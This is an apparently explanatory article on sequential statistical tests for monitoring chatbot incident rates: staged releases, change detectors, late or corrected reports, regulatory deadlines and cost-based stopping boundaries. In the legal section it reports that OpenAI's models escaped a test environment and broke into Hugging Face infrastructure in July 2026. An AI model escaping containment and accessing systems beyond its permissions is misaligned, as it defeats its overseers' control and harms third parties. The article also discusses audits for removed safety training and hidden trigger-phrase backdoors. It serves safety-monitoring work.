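The team must choose *r* before it sees the data, but it can split the bet across several values. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that the average of several e-values is also a valid e-value, with no correction for multiple tests. If the bettor puts 50 cents on *r* = 2 and 50 cents on *r* = 10, the thresholds in the table rise by one incident, to 12 and 17, but the test can now stop the chatbot after 2 incidents in the first 56,000 conversations.

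As with the earlier tests, the guarantee depends on a correct baseline. If the true acceptable rate is 2.5 per million instead of 2, an acceptable chatbot has about a 27% chance of eventually triggering a stop.

### Confidence sequences

A team usually wants an estimate of the incident rate as well as a decision. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one analysis, so if the team checks it repeatedly as data arrive, the chance that it excludes the true rate at least once is more than 5%. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate.

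The same bets can produce a range of plausible incident rates. Each possible rate has its own bettor, who starts with $1 and bets that the true rate is twice the assigned one. The team rules out a rate once its bettor reaches $20, and the remaining rates form the range. The bettor assigned to the true rate is playing a fair game, so there is at most a 5% chance that the team ever rules that rate out.

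After 2 million conversations with 11 incidents, the sequence excludes every rate below 2.3 per million. An ordinary one-sided 95% lower limit would be higher, at 3.1, but a team could rely on it only if it checked the data only once. The test stops the chatbot as soon as the sequence excludes a rate of 2 per million, so the two always agree. These bets give only a lower limit, but adding bets that the true rate is lower than the rate being tested would give an upper limit too.

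### Netflix's release tests

Netflix avoids the problem of a wrong baseline with a concurrent control group. Its *canary tests* compare a small random group of users on the new version with another on the existing one. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report that Netflix engineers had been repeating tests designed for a single analysis to catch problems early. This produced many false alarms, and developers looked for faults that did not exist.

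The replacement compares whole distributions instead of averages. One measure is the delay between pressing play and the video starting. A new version could leave the average delay unchanged while making the longest delays worse, and the users who already wait longest are the most likely to leave. The test puts a confidence sequence around each version's distribution and raises an alarm when the two sequences no longer overlap.

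For events such as errors, the test compares the gaps between consecutive events. It treats the events as a *renewal process*, meaning the gaps are independent draws from a single distribution. This is less restrictive than the Poisson model, which requires a particular distribution of gaps. A second stopping rule ends the test when the data show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer has chosen. Without this rule, a test of a good release could run forever.

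In one case, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the old method would have taken at least 30 minutes. They warn that the renewal model becomes doubtful in longer tests, because usage changes over the day.

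An earlier method, from Lindon and Malek's *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020), copes with such changes and needs no baseline rate, because it uses only which version each incident comes from. If two equally safe versions have equal traffic, the next incident is equally likely to come from either, whatever the time of day. The test starts with even odds on whether the versions differ, updates the odds after each incident, and stops when they reach 20 to 1 in favor of a difference. If the first eight incidents all came from the new version, the odds would be 28 to 1.

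This method took less than a second to find a bug that affected about 60% of devices. In a comparison of two sign-up pages, Lindon and Malek first assumed that each page had a constant success rate, but the confidence sequence eventually ruled out every possible rate because the real rates were changing. The ratio between the two pages' rates was stable, and they used it to identify the better page in about one week instead of the planned nine.

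These results come faster when the events are more common. Netflix counts successful video starts, which happen in huge numbers. If the chatbot's developer gives a new version to 1% of its million daily conversations, it should expect one serious incident every 50 days at the baseline rate, however often it checks.

### Choosing the size of the next stage

In a *staged release*, the developer decides how fast exposure grows. The pace does not affect the anytime-valid test, because *m* depends only on how many conversations the new version has had. But it determines how many people a bad version can harm before the team finds out.

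Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a system at Uber that makes this decision automatically:

1. It gives the new feature to about 1% of users and selects an equally large control group.
2. A sequential test compares the two groups continuously. If it detects harm, the system alerts the developers, and either they or the system can turn the feature off.
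3. If there is no alarm, the system estimates the feature's effect and the uncertainty around it.
4. It then calculates the largest number of users who could have the feature without the risk of a large total loss exceeding a set limit.
5. It repeats the process until half of users have the feature. The final move to everyone requires enough data to detect the smallest effect that the developers care about.

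For harm, the fourth step works as follows. Suppose the chatbot team will accept a 10% chance of causing more than *C* extra incidents. If its estimate of the extra incidents per conversation is *d*, with a standard error of *s*, the total number of conversations it can allow on the new version is

*N* = *C* / (*d* + 1.28*s*)

The 1.28 comes from the normal distribution. A normally distributed variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.28 standard deviations 10% of the time. With a limit of 4 extra incidents, an estimate of zero extra incidents per million conversations and a standard error of 2 per million, the team can allow 1.56 million conversations. If more data halve the standard error, the total doubles to 3.1 million. But if the estimate also rises to 1 extra incident per million, the total is only 1.75 million.

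The Uber team compared this method with two others, one that followed a fixed timetable and one that chose each stage to give the test enough power. Using real data from a harmless feature, the team simulated 200 harmless releases and 200 in which it had artificially worsened the results by about 5%.

| Method | Average time to detect harm | Average time to release a harmless feature | Harmful releases that exceeded the loss limit |
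|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable, slow | 58 hours | 67 hours | 12% |
| Timetable, fast | 52 hours | 63 hours | 22% |
| Based on power | 54 hours | 60 hours | 14% |
| Based on risk | 44 hours | 52 hours | 12% |

The risk-based method was supposed to keep the last figure at 10%. It did no better on this than the slow timetable, but it caught harmful features sooner and released harmless ones faster.

The tests also showed that a method raises too many false alarms if it treats repeated sessions by the same person as independent. A user with a faulty app may have ten bad sessions, for example. Zhao and colleagues divide users into ten groups and estimate the uncertainty from how much the result changes when they leave out each group in turn. This brought the false-alarm rate back below 5%. A chatbot team would need something similar if one user could cause several incidents.

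### A budget for harm

Uber's method applies its 10% limit afresh at each stage, so the chance of exceeding the loss limit at some point in the release can be higher. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, limit the risk for the release as a whole. Their algorithm, developed at Harvard and LinkedIn, has five steps:

1. The team sets a total budget for harm and the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it.
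2. It divides that chance among the stages. With ten equal stages and a total of 5%, each stage gets 0.51%, because 0.9949 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.95.
3. Before each stage, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget the release has already used. This requires a control group, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same users on the old version.
4. It finds the largest group, up to half of users, for which the chance of exceeding the budget is within that stage's share. If no group is small enough, nobody gets the new version.
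5. After the stage, it updates its estimates and repeats the calculation.

A team can also hold back part of the budget for later stages. In simulations of a product that was harmful at first and improved as developers fixed it, holding some back led to a faster release overall. A team that used its whole budget early had none left when the product became safe.

Li and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated releases for each of several kinds of outcome. The releases exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, well within the permitted 5%, even when outcomes were yes-or-no or had occasional extreme values. The algorithm failed when the product became more harmful at every stage, because it predicts the next stage's harm from earlier stages and so kept underestimating it. It also assumes that users' outcomes are independent and that one user's version does not affect another user.

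### Where rare and delayed harms defeat these methods

The simulations used common outcomes. Uber's measure was true of 70% of sessions, and the yes-or-no outcomes in the LinkedIn study had probabilities of 42% and 58%. A few hundred users are enough for a reasonable estimate of the effect and its uncertainty when outcomes are this common.

Serious incidents can be too rare for either algorithm to detect a difference in risk. Suppose the chatbot's developer gives the new version to 1% of users for a day, with a control group of the same size, and each group has 10,000 conversations. Even if the new version is ten times as dangerous as the baseline, there is an 80% chance that neither group has an incident. Both algorithms estimate the spread of outcomes from the data, so if every conversation has the same outcome, the estimated effect and its uncertainty are both zero. Uber's formula would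 then allow an unlimited number of users, and only the 50% cap would limit the release.

By the rule of three, after 10,000 conversations without an incident, the team can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 300 per million. At that rate, a second day with 5% of users would bring about 15 incidents. In general, a stage with as many conversations as all the incident-free stages before it could bring 3 incidents, and one with ten times as many could bring 30. A team that wants to lower these numbers must either widen the release more slowly or rely on evidence from before the release, such as near misses in testing.

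Delayed harm causes the same mistake. An example timetable for the Uber system goes from 1% to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of users, with a day at each stage. If incidents take four days to be discovered, the system will detect none of them before it releases the feature to everyone. By then, the new chatbot would have had 760,000 conversations and, at ten times the baseline rate, about 15 incidents. Making each stage longer than the usual delay would help with harms that appear within days, but not with those that build up over months.

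### Detecting a later change

The methods so far suit a version that was too dangerous from the start. But a chatbot may also become more dangerous months after release, for example when users discover a new way around its safeguards. The anytime-valid test is slow to detect this change, because the bettor loses money while the product is safe.

Suppose the chatbot has a million conversations a day and stays at the baseline rate for 100 days before its rate doubles. By then the bettor's dollar has shrunk to almost nothing, and she has to win all of it back, so the alarm would come about 84 days after the doubling.

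A *change detector* does not let past safety count against a new alarm. The CUSUM method, which dates from the 1950s, resets the bettor's wealth to $1 whenever it falls below that amount. The Shiryaev–Roberts method gives her an extra dollar to bet each day. If yesterday's total was *M*, today's is

2^*c* · e^(−2) · (*M* + 1)

where *c* is the day's incident count and 2 is the number expected at the baseline rate.

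*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends both methods to data that follow no standard distribution. In its proof of the guarantee, every dollar is in a fair game while the chatbot is safe, so the bettor's average total cannot exceed the number of dollars she has received. If she stops on reaching $365, she must have received at least $365 on average. She receives one dollar a day, so a safe chatbot runs for an average of at least 365 days before a false alarm. If the rate doubles, this detector takes roughly a week to respond, however long the chatbot had been safe.

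The guarantee is weaker than the one for a test. It limits how often false alarms occur, but a detector that runs for long enough can be certain to raise one. A team can keep the total probability of a false alarm below 5% by giving the bettor smaller and smaller stakes that add up to no more than $1. But a problem that begins later takes longer to detect, because the later stakes are smaller. For a product with no planned end, occasional false alarms seem better than slower detection, provided that the team can investigate before it withdraws anything.

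Shin and colleagues demonstrated their method on eight seasons of Cleveland Cavaliers basketball results. They assumed only that no game would be decided by more than 80 points. The detector identified the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

### What researchers have tried on AI systems

Several groups have applied these methods to AI models, mostly in experiments. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) compares a model that has passed its safety checks with a later version. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a classifier scores each answer for toxicity. A small neural network learns to bet on the difference between the scores, and the test raises an alarm when the winnings reach $20. The test requires no access to the model's internals, so an outside regulator could run it.

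The researchers removed the safety training from three open models to varying degrees. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. It raised false alarms less than 5% of the time when the two versions were identical. The auditor can set a tolerance so that trivial changes do not raise an alarm. But the test is not designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model misbehave, and many serious incidents could be of this kind.

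Choosing the prompts as the audit proceeds might find such failures sooner. But it would invalidate an ordinary test, because an auditor who concentrates on weak spots will make the model look worse than it is on average. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing whether the system meets a minimum standard in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. If it does, a bet on failure has no expected profit in any such group, so the auditor can use all the results so far to choose the next group.

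They run a second bet against the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group. The audit ends when either bet reaches $20. The system fails if the first bet gets there first and passes this audit if the second does. Passing is good evidence of safety only if the auditor was good at finding failures. In their experiments, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed systems with a serious weakness.

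One experiment tested an AI system that extracts information about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy across 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The required standard was 83%. The adaptive auditor learned which categories were weak and concentrated on them. The best version of the test combined this with change detection, which avoided a penalty for early failed guesses. In a separate experiment with science questions, the auditor needed only 15 to 25 cases when the weak area was known in advance.

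Monitoring can also happen inside a single conversation, where an alarm stops one answer instead of the whole product. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors based on betting with a much simpler rule, which stops the answer when a safety score falls below a threshold chosen from labeled examples. The simple rule was competitive at catching bad answers and caught them earlier. One of the betting monitors exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate in some tests on a weaker model.

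The quality of the safety score mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught nearly all harmful answers with a classifier trained for the task, but fewer than 80% with a general-purpose one. A developer with limited time should probably improve its classifier before adopting a more sophisticated test.

On real data, a detector may also respond to changes that have nothing to do with harm. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that, on real streams of forecasts, e-detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. This happened because the data did not meet the assumptions of the mathematics, which was itself sound. *WATCH* (2025) proposes a monitor that adapts to mild changes in the data, raises an alarm for harmful ones and helps to find the cause.

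The paper recommends running the finished system on data known to be clean and publishing the number of alarms. A chatbot team could do this with several months of records from an acceptable version before letting the detector trigger a rollback. In the forecasting study, the automatic response to the alarms caused the damage, and none of the methods the paper reviews limits the harm from responding to a false alarm.

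## When reports arrive late or are later corrected

The boundaries described so far assume that the team has a complete count at each look and that the count will not change later. In practice, the data lag behind events for three reasons.

Some harm takes time to occur. A user may become dependent on a chatbot over months, so a version released last week cannot yet have caused this harm. Other harm occurs at once but takes time to appear in the data. A parent may find a dangerous conversation on a child's phone weeks after it took place. Finally, reports take time to verify. Reviewers have to read the conversation, and may have to wait for a medical record or an engineer's analysis, before they can confirm or reject an incident.

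A better reporting channel shortens the reporting delay, and extra reviewers speed up verification, but detecting harm that has not happened yet requires longer follow-up. If a team counts reports before it has finished checking them, its count can go down as well as up.

### How late reports weaken a boundary

The chatbot team has a boundary of 9 incidents after 2 million conversations. Suppose the team has received reports of only half the incidents by then. At the feared rate of 4 per million, on average 8 incidents have occurred and the team knows of 4.

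| Situation at the first look | Boundary | Chance of a stop at the baseline rate | Chance of a stop at the feared rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports in | 9 | 2.1% | 41% |
| Half the reports in, same boundary | 9 | 0.02% | 2% |
| Half the reports in, new boundary | 6 | 1.7% | 21% |

If the team keeps the boundary of 9, the first look becomes almost useless, because the team is comparing half the incidents with a boundary set for all of them. At the baseline rate, the team should expect 2 reports by this time, not 4, and the same spending rule then gives a boundary of 6. This raises the chance of a stop to 21%. The rest of the loss comes from reports that have not yet arrived, so recalculating the boundary cannot recover it.

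### Estimating how many reports are still to come

*Nowcasting* means estimating the current number of events from the reports received so far. Public-health agencies use it to follow epidemics. For a stopping rule, the method has four steps:

1. For past incidents, the team records the date of the conversation and the date on which the incident entered the monitored data.
2. It calculates the share of reports that arrived within one day, two days and so on. It uses only incidents old enough for nearly all reports to be in, because an incident from yesterday can appear in the data only if its report took less than a day.
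3. For each day since the release, it multiplies the number of incidents expected at the baseline rate by the share of reports that should have arrived by now.
4. It adds up the results and sets the boundary from the total.

Suppose that by the first look, the team has received 70% of the reports about the first day's conversations and 30% of the reports about the second day's. At 2 incidents a day, the team should expect to have 2 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 2 reports.

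Scaling the count up instead of scaling the expected number down is fine for a chart of the trend, but it multiplies the random variation along with the count. Five reports would become an estimated 10 incidents, which seems to exceed the boundary of 9. But an acceptable chatbot has a 5.3% chance of producing 5 or more reports by then, and the plan allows only 3.1%.

In their study of Korean vaccines, Jeong and colleagues scaled down the expected number of events to allow for late reports. They used the delays from early 2020 rather than those from 2019, when insurance claims arrived more slowly. Assuming faster reporting leaves the expected count higher, which makes false signals less likely but real ones harder to detect.

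The method's main weakness is that delays can change, possibly just when incidents increase. *A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data* notes that reports may speed up in a high-transmission season because doctors are more alert, or slow down because the health system is overloaded. Similarly, a news story about a chatbot could speed up reports, and a backlog of cases for review could slow them down. If the team assumes that half the reports are in when three quarters are, an acceptable chatbot has an 8.4% chance of reaching the boundary of 6. If the team makes the same assumption when only a quarter are in, a chatbot at the feared rate has a 1.7% chance of reaching it.

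Reporting delays can be hard to measure. Leite, Andrews and Thomas (2017), in *Timeliness of recording in the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD)*, compared hospital diagnosis dates with the dates on which British family doctors' systems recorded the same conditions. The recording dates were not always reliable, because a software update or a mass transfer of records could change them. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping a log of entry dates that nobody can overwrite.

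A simpler remedy, which needs no model of the delay, is to repeat the analysis as more reports arrive. Each Monday, New York City's health department looked for unusual numbers of cases in the four weeks up to the previous Saturday, but the median report took 5 days to arrive. *Refining Historical Limits Method to Improve Disease Cluster Detection* describes how the department began to analyze the same four weeks again on later Mondays. But each repeat is another look at the data, so a team with a formal stopping rule would have to give it a share of the false-alarm probability.

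### Counting people whose follow-up is incomplete

Nowcasting does not help much when the harm takes months to develop. Many trials define a safety outcome over a fixed window, such as rejection of a bone marrow transplant within 100 days. The usual stopping rules count a patient only after the whole window has passed, so they use no data from recent patients.

Martens, Lian and Logan (2025), in *TITE-Safety*, count each of these patients as a fraction. A patient who has gone 40 days of a 100-day window without the outcome counts as 0.4. Anyone who has had the outcome counts as 1, and so does anyone who can no longer have it, for example because they died of something else. The sum is the *effective sample size*, and the stopping boundary depends on this instead of the number of patients enrolled. In their redesign of a transplant trial for children with sickle cell disease, one rule stops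 the trial at 4 events if the effective sample size is between 4 and 6.99, at 5 events up to 11.27, and at 6 up to 15.73.

In simulated trials of 50 patients with an accepted toxicity rate of 10%, partial counting reduced the number of patients harmed when the true rate was 25% or more. The reduction was 5–8% with a 30-day window and 15–22% with a 100-day window, while power stayed about the same. The benefit grows with the window because more patients are partway through it at any time.

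The Pocock-shaped boundary was the exception. With a check after every patient, it used at least half of its false-alarm probability on the first tenth of the patients and was very strict after that. A shape that works well with two or five looks can therefore be a poor choice for continuous checking.

The method assumes that harm is equally likely at any point in the window. If most harm comes early, a patient who is 40 days in has passed most of the risk but still counts as only 0.4 of a patient, so false alarms become more common. In simulations designed for a 5% false-alarm rate, the actual rate was 5–7% when harm came early and 2–5% when it came late. Rules that instead assumed a constant rate of harm did worse, and some had false-alarm rates above 10%.

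A developer could apply this to emotional dependence. Suppose 100 people a day start using a companion chatbot, and the developer follows each of them for 90 days. After 90 days, it has 9,000 users. Almost none have completed the window, but they give an effective sample of about 4,500. Users who quit are harder to handle than patients who die. The developer can count them as fully observed only if they can no longer come to harm, but they may be worse off after leaving without the developer finding out.

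### When late reports weaken the case for a stop

Reports keep arriving after a team has stopped a product, and they may not support the decision to stop. *Group sequential tests for delayed responses* (Hampson and Jennison, 2013) gives the example of a trial of a cholesterol treatment that measures patients four weeks after they start. At the first look, the test statistic is 2.4, above the stopping boundary of 2.3, so the trial stops. But about 16 patients have started treatment and have no result yet. When their results come in, the statistic falls to 2.1, and it is unclear whether the trial has succeeded.

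Patients like these are said to be in the *pipeline*, and there can be many of them. In a stroke trial with a 90-day outcome, the monitoring board recommended ending recruitment when 140 patients had results and another 89 had incomplete records.

Hampson and Jennison plan from the start for results still in the pipeline by setting separate boundaries for two decisions. Crossing the first boundary stops recruitment. The researchers then wait for the remaining results and compare the full data with the second boundary. This boundary is usually lower, so a modest fall in the statistic does not overturn the result.

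Reversals are rare overall, with a probability of at most 1% in the main example. They matter most in close cases. In one two-stage design, the pipeline holds 30% of the maximum sample. When a treatment only just reaches the boundary in that design, the late results reverse the finding 54% of the time if the treatment is ineffective and 4% of the time if it works.

The same approach suits a chatbot, because a developer can return users to the previous version while it waits. Suppose again that half the reports are in at the first look. The team could use this plan:

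1. If there are at least 5 reports, it pauses the new version.
2. It waits for the remaining reports about the first 2 million conversations.
3. If the total is 8 or more, the version stays withdrawn. Otherwise, the release resumes.
4. After 4 million conversations, it again waits for all the reports, and withdraws the version if the total is 14 or more.

At the feared rate, the chance of a pause at the first look is 37%, close to the 41% with complete data and well above the 21% for a single boundary of 6. The chance of withdrawing an acceptable chatbot is 4.9%, and the power is 74%, the same as in the original plan. The confirming threshold can be 8 instead of 9 because a false alarm now has to pass two tests.

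The drawback is a 5.3% chance of pausing an acceptable chatbot at the first look. After a pause, late reports would clear an acceptable chatbot 57% of the time, compared with 13% for one at the feared rate. The team fixes the confirming threshold before seeing any data, so it cannot use a few encouraging reports as an excuse to restart.

### Slowing the release until reports catch up

The number of incidents that have happened but that the team does not yet know about is the incident rate multiplied by the number of conversations per day and the average delay in days. At the feared rate, with a million conversations a day and a four-day delay, there are about 16 such incidents. With 100,000 conversations a day and the same delay, there are about 1.6.

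Reporting delays are a bigger problem when use is growing. If use doubles every day and each report arrives three days after the incident, the team knows of only an eighth of the incidents so far. If use grows by 10% a day, the team knows of about three quarters.

Delay also takes away much of the benefit of looking early. With immediate results, Hampson and Jennison's best design with three analyses needs about 30% fewer patients on average than a trial with a single analysis at the end. The saving falls by about half when the delay is a quarter of the recruitment period. They cite a trial design in which halving the recruitment rate and measuring the outcome after 12 weeks instead of 26 cut the pipeline from 208 patients to 48.

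Slower recruitment also delays the final result. The chatbot team still needs 4 million conversations, which take 40 days at 100,000 a day. If the new version fixes a known danger, the delay could cause more harm than it prevents. For most updates, a slow start seems to do little harm, because users still have the old version. The team could also speed up recruitment once enough time has passed for most of the early reports to arrive.

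### When a counted incident turns out to be wrong

*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) examines what happens when data are corrected after a test. Its example compares the 28 days after a vaccination with the next 56 days. If the vaccine is harmless, each adverse event has a one-in-three chance of falling in the first period. After four events, the test signals a problem only if all four fall in that period, which has a 1.2% probability for a harmless vaccine.

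Suppose this happens, and the researchers later learn that one event belonged to the second period. They have in effect raised the alarm with three events out of four, and a harmless vaccine would produce a result at least that bad 11% of the time. The plan allowed a 2.5% chance of a false alarm for this test and 5% for the whole series.

Some monitoring programs freeze the data as they stood at each test, even if the data later prove wrong. Others start again as though they had not used any of their false-alarm probability. Silva and Maro consider neither approach satisfactory. In their alternative, *robust alpha spending*, the team states in advance how many counted events could turn out to be false. It then sets the boundaries so that the false-alarm probability stays at its target even if that many are false. In the simplest case, this means adding that number to every boundary. The team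 also extends the maximum length of monitoring to preserve statistical power.

They simulated 1,000 runs for each combination of margin and error. The next table shows their results for Poisson counts, as in the chatbot example, with a target of 5%.

| | No margin | Margin of 1 | Margin of 2 | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms if no event is false | 4.8% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| If 1 event is false | 8.5% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
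| If 2 events are false | 11.9% | 7.7% | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| If 3 events are false | 17.0% | 12.8% | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| Average events before an alarm at twice the baseline, if none is false | 16.1 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 23.4 |

The method works as intended when the margin is large enough, and power stayed above 90% throughout. But with each unit added to the margin, two or three more events occur before an alarm.

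Suppose one counted incident at each look later proves false. The boundaries of 9 and 14 then stop the chatbot at 8 and 13 real incidents, which are the unadjusted thresholds and carry a 9.0% chance of a false alarm. Raising the boundaries to 10 and 15 brings that chance back to 4.5%. But if every incident is genuine, the higher boundaries reduce the power from 74% to 65% unless the team collects more data.

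Silva and Maro suggest choosing the margin by extracting the same test dataset after each update and measuring how much it changes. In one of their examples, reviewers had misclassified about 10% of events and a margin of 2 was enough, partly because errors in opposite directions canceled out. A chatbot team that counts unverified reports should not expect its errors to cancel out, since false reports all raise the count. For serious incidents, with only a handful per look, the team would probably do better to verify each case before the test. Adding incidents that the team missed earlier does not increase false alarms.

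### Reports that never arrive

All these corrections assume that the missing reports will come eventually. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether public data on AI incidents could support the methods health agencies use for epidemics. In their sample of 75 self-driving vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, which is largely news-based, the mean delay between event and report was 170 days.

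California requires companies that test self-driving vehicles there to report every collision within ten days, which provides a check on the news-based data. The researchers sorted each month into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated", once using the news-based incidents and once using the mandatory reports. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

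Delay was not the main cause of the mismatch. The monthly counts from the database and the companies had a correlation of only 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months never produced a statistically significant match. The database had no incidents in more than half the months, although companies reported collisions in every month. News organizations cover the dramatic crashes and ignore the rest, and nowcasting cannot correct for incidents the news never covers.

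Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who know the industry can still draw useful conclusions from such data. They traced the main changes in California to particular companies arriving or leaving. But they were reconstructing well-known events, and they assumed that developers rarely make their cars more dangerous. A stopping rule has to test that assumption, so it needs a complete record of incidents, such as the developer's own logs or mandatory reports.

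### Watching a proxy in the meantime

Banks face a similar wait with card fraud, which they may confirm only weeks after a payment, when a customer complains. Until then, many watch for changes in the transactions. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested this approach on about 590,000 transactions, with artificial changes and waits of 30 to 180 days for confirmation. The monitor detected every change in the mix of transactions, but it detected nothing when the transactions looked the same and only which ones were fraudulent had changed.

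No method that uses only the inputs could have done so. Fraudsters exploit this by making their payments resemble ordinary ones. For a chatbot, such a monitor would detect an influx of teenagers or a surge in medical questions but miss a new version that gave worse answers to the same questions. It would also raise alarms about harmless changes, such as students returning in September.

Some monitors estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence scores. Solozobov points out that this works only while those scores remain accurate. When the link between inputs and outcomes changes, the scores usually become too high, so the monitor overestimates the model's accuracy when the team most needs a reliable estimate.

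A proxy closer to the harm can do better. Hampson and Jennison describe a trial that tests whether a treatment prevents bone fractures over five years and also measures bone density after one year. Their method uses the early measurement to help predict the missing outcomes, but the final test is still based on fractures. A chatbot developer could make similar use of signs of heavy reliance in a user's first month, once it has enough completed cases to know how well those signs predict later harm. Until then, a change in the proxy is a reason to investigate or to hold the release at its current size.

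### Legal deadlines for reporting

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The table lists the main EU, California and New York deadlines as of December 2026.

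| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models already on the market by then |
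| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Unclear in practice |

The New York deadline comes from *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The wording of Article 55 comes from *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* (act legal). The day limits for Article 73 come from the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

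The EU's 2026 amendments make it unclear when Article 73's reporting duty takes effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) says the amendments postpone the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the delay covers Sections 1–3 of Chapter III, and other obligations keep their original dates unless the amendments address them. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it still appears to apply from August 2, 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so the duty may have little practical effect until the later dates.

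Jurisdictions' reporting thresholds differ as much as their deadlines. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

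These deadlines are too long for a developer to use as its own monitoring schedule. At a million conversations a day, a chatbot at the feared rate causes 12 serious incidents in 72 hours and 60 in 15 days. The EU and California periods also begin only when the company learns of the incident. A regulator applying its own stopping boundary to these reports would have to allow for the time before discovery as well as the legal reporting period.

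## How the costs of stopping and continuing move the boundary

Most of the boundaries so far start from a false-alarm probability of about 5%, a convention that ignores how much harm a bad version does and how much users lose from a needless stop. Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, call a constant threshold arbitrary and propose choosing the one that minimizes the average of the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed problem. If researchers know which error is more likely or more serious, they can give it more weight.

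If the chatbot is checked only once, after 2 million conversations, a boundary of 6 incidents gives the lowest unweighted average of the two error probabilities. With that boundary, there is a 21% chance of a false alarm and a 19% chance of missing a doubled incident rate. If the single check comes after 4 million conversations, the best boundary is 12 incidents, and the chance of a false alarm falls to 11%.

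Costs can push the threshold in either direction. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used data on the burden of disease in the United States to weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. The standard false-alarm threshold is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, they calculated a best threshold of 23.9% to 27.8%. For prostate cancer, it was 1.2% to 1.5%.

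### A boundary from stated costs

Let *p* be the probability, given the data, that the incident rate is too high. Let *C* be the cost of continuing when it is too high, and *S* the cost of stopping when it is not. Continuing then has an expected cost of *pC*, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*S*. Stopping is cheaper when

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *S*/*C*

The left side is the odds that the rate is too high. To calculate them, the team multiplies the odds it gave before release by the ratio from Wald's test, which compares how well the two rates explain the data. Suppose the chatbot team starts with a 10% probability that the new version has doubled the incident rate and a 90% probability that the rate is still at the baseline. After 2 million conversations and *c* incidents, the odds of a doubled rate are

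(1/9) × 2^*c* × e^(−4)

| Relative costs | Odds needed to stop | Boundary | Probability of a doubled rate at the boundary | Chance of a stop at the baseline rate | Chance of a stop at the feared rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing costs five times as much | 0.2 | 7 | 21% | 11% | 69% |
| Equal | 1 | 9 | 51% | 2.1% | 41% |
| Stopping costs four times as much | 4 | 11 | 81% | 0.3% | 18% |

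With the first set of costs, the team should stop the chatbot even though it is probably fine, because the 21% chance that continuing is a serious mistake outweighs the 79% chance that stopping is a minor one.

The team does not need precise costs. Each incident doubles the odds, so if the team's estimate of *S*/*C* is off by a factor of two, the boundary moves by only one incident. The team can also work backward from a boundary to the costs it implies. The O'Brien–Fleming-type plan, for example, had a first boundary of 11. A team that starts with a 10% probability and chooses 11 is acting as though a needless stop costs between two and four times as much as continuing with a bad version. If nobody on the team believes that, the boundary is too high.

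The initial probability matters as much as the costs. With equal costs, the boundary is 13 if the team starts with a probability of 1% and 6 if it starts with 50%. The team could estimate this probability from the share of past updates that made the product more dangerous, adjusted for the results of testing before release.

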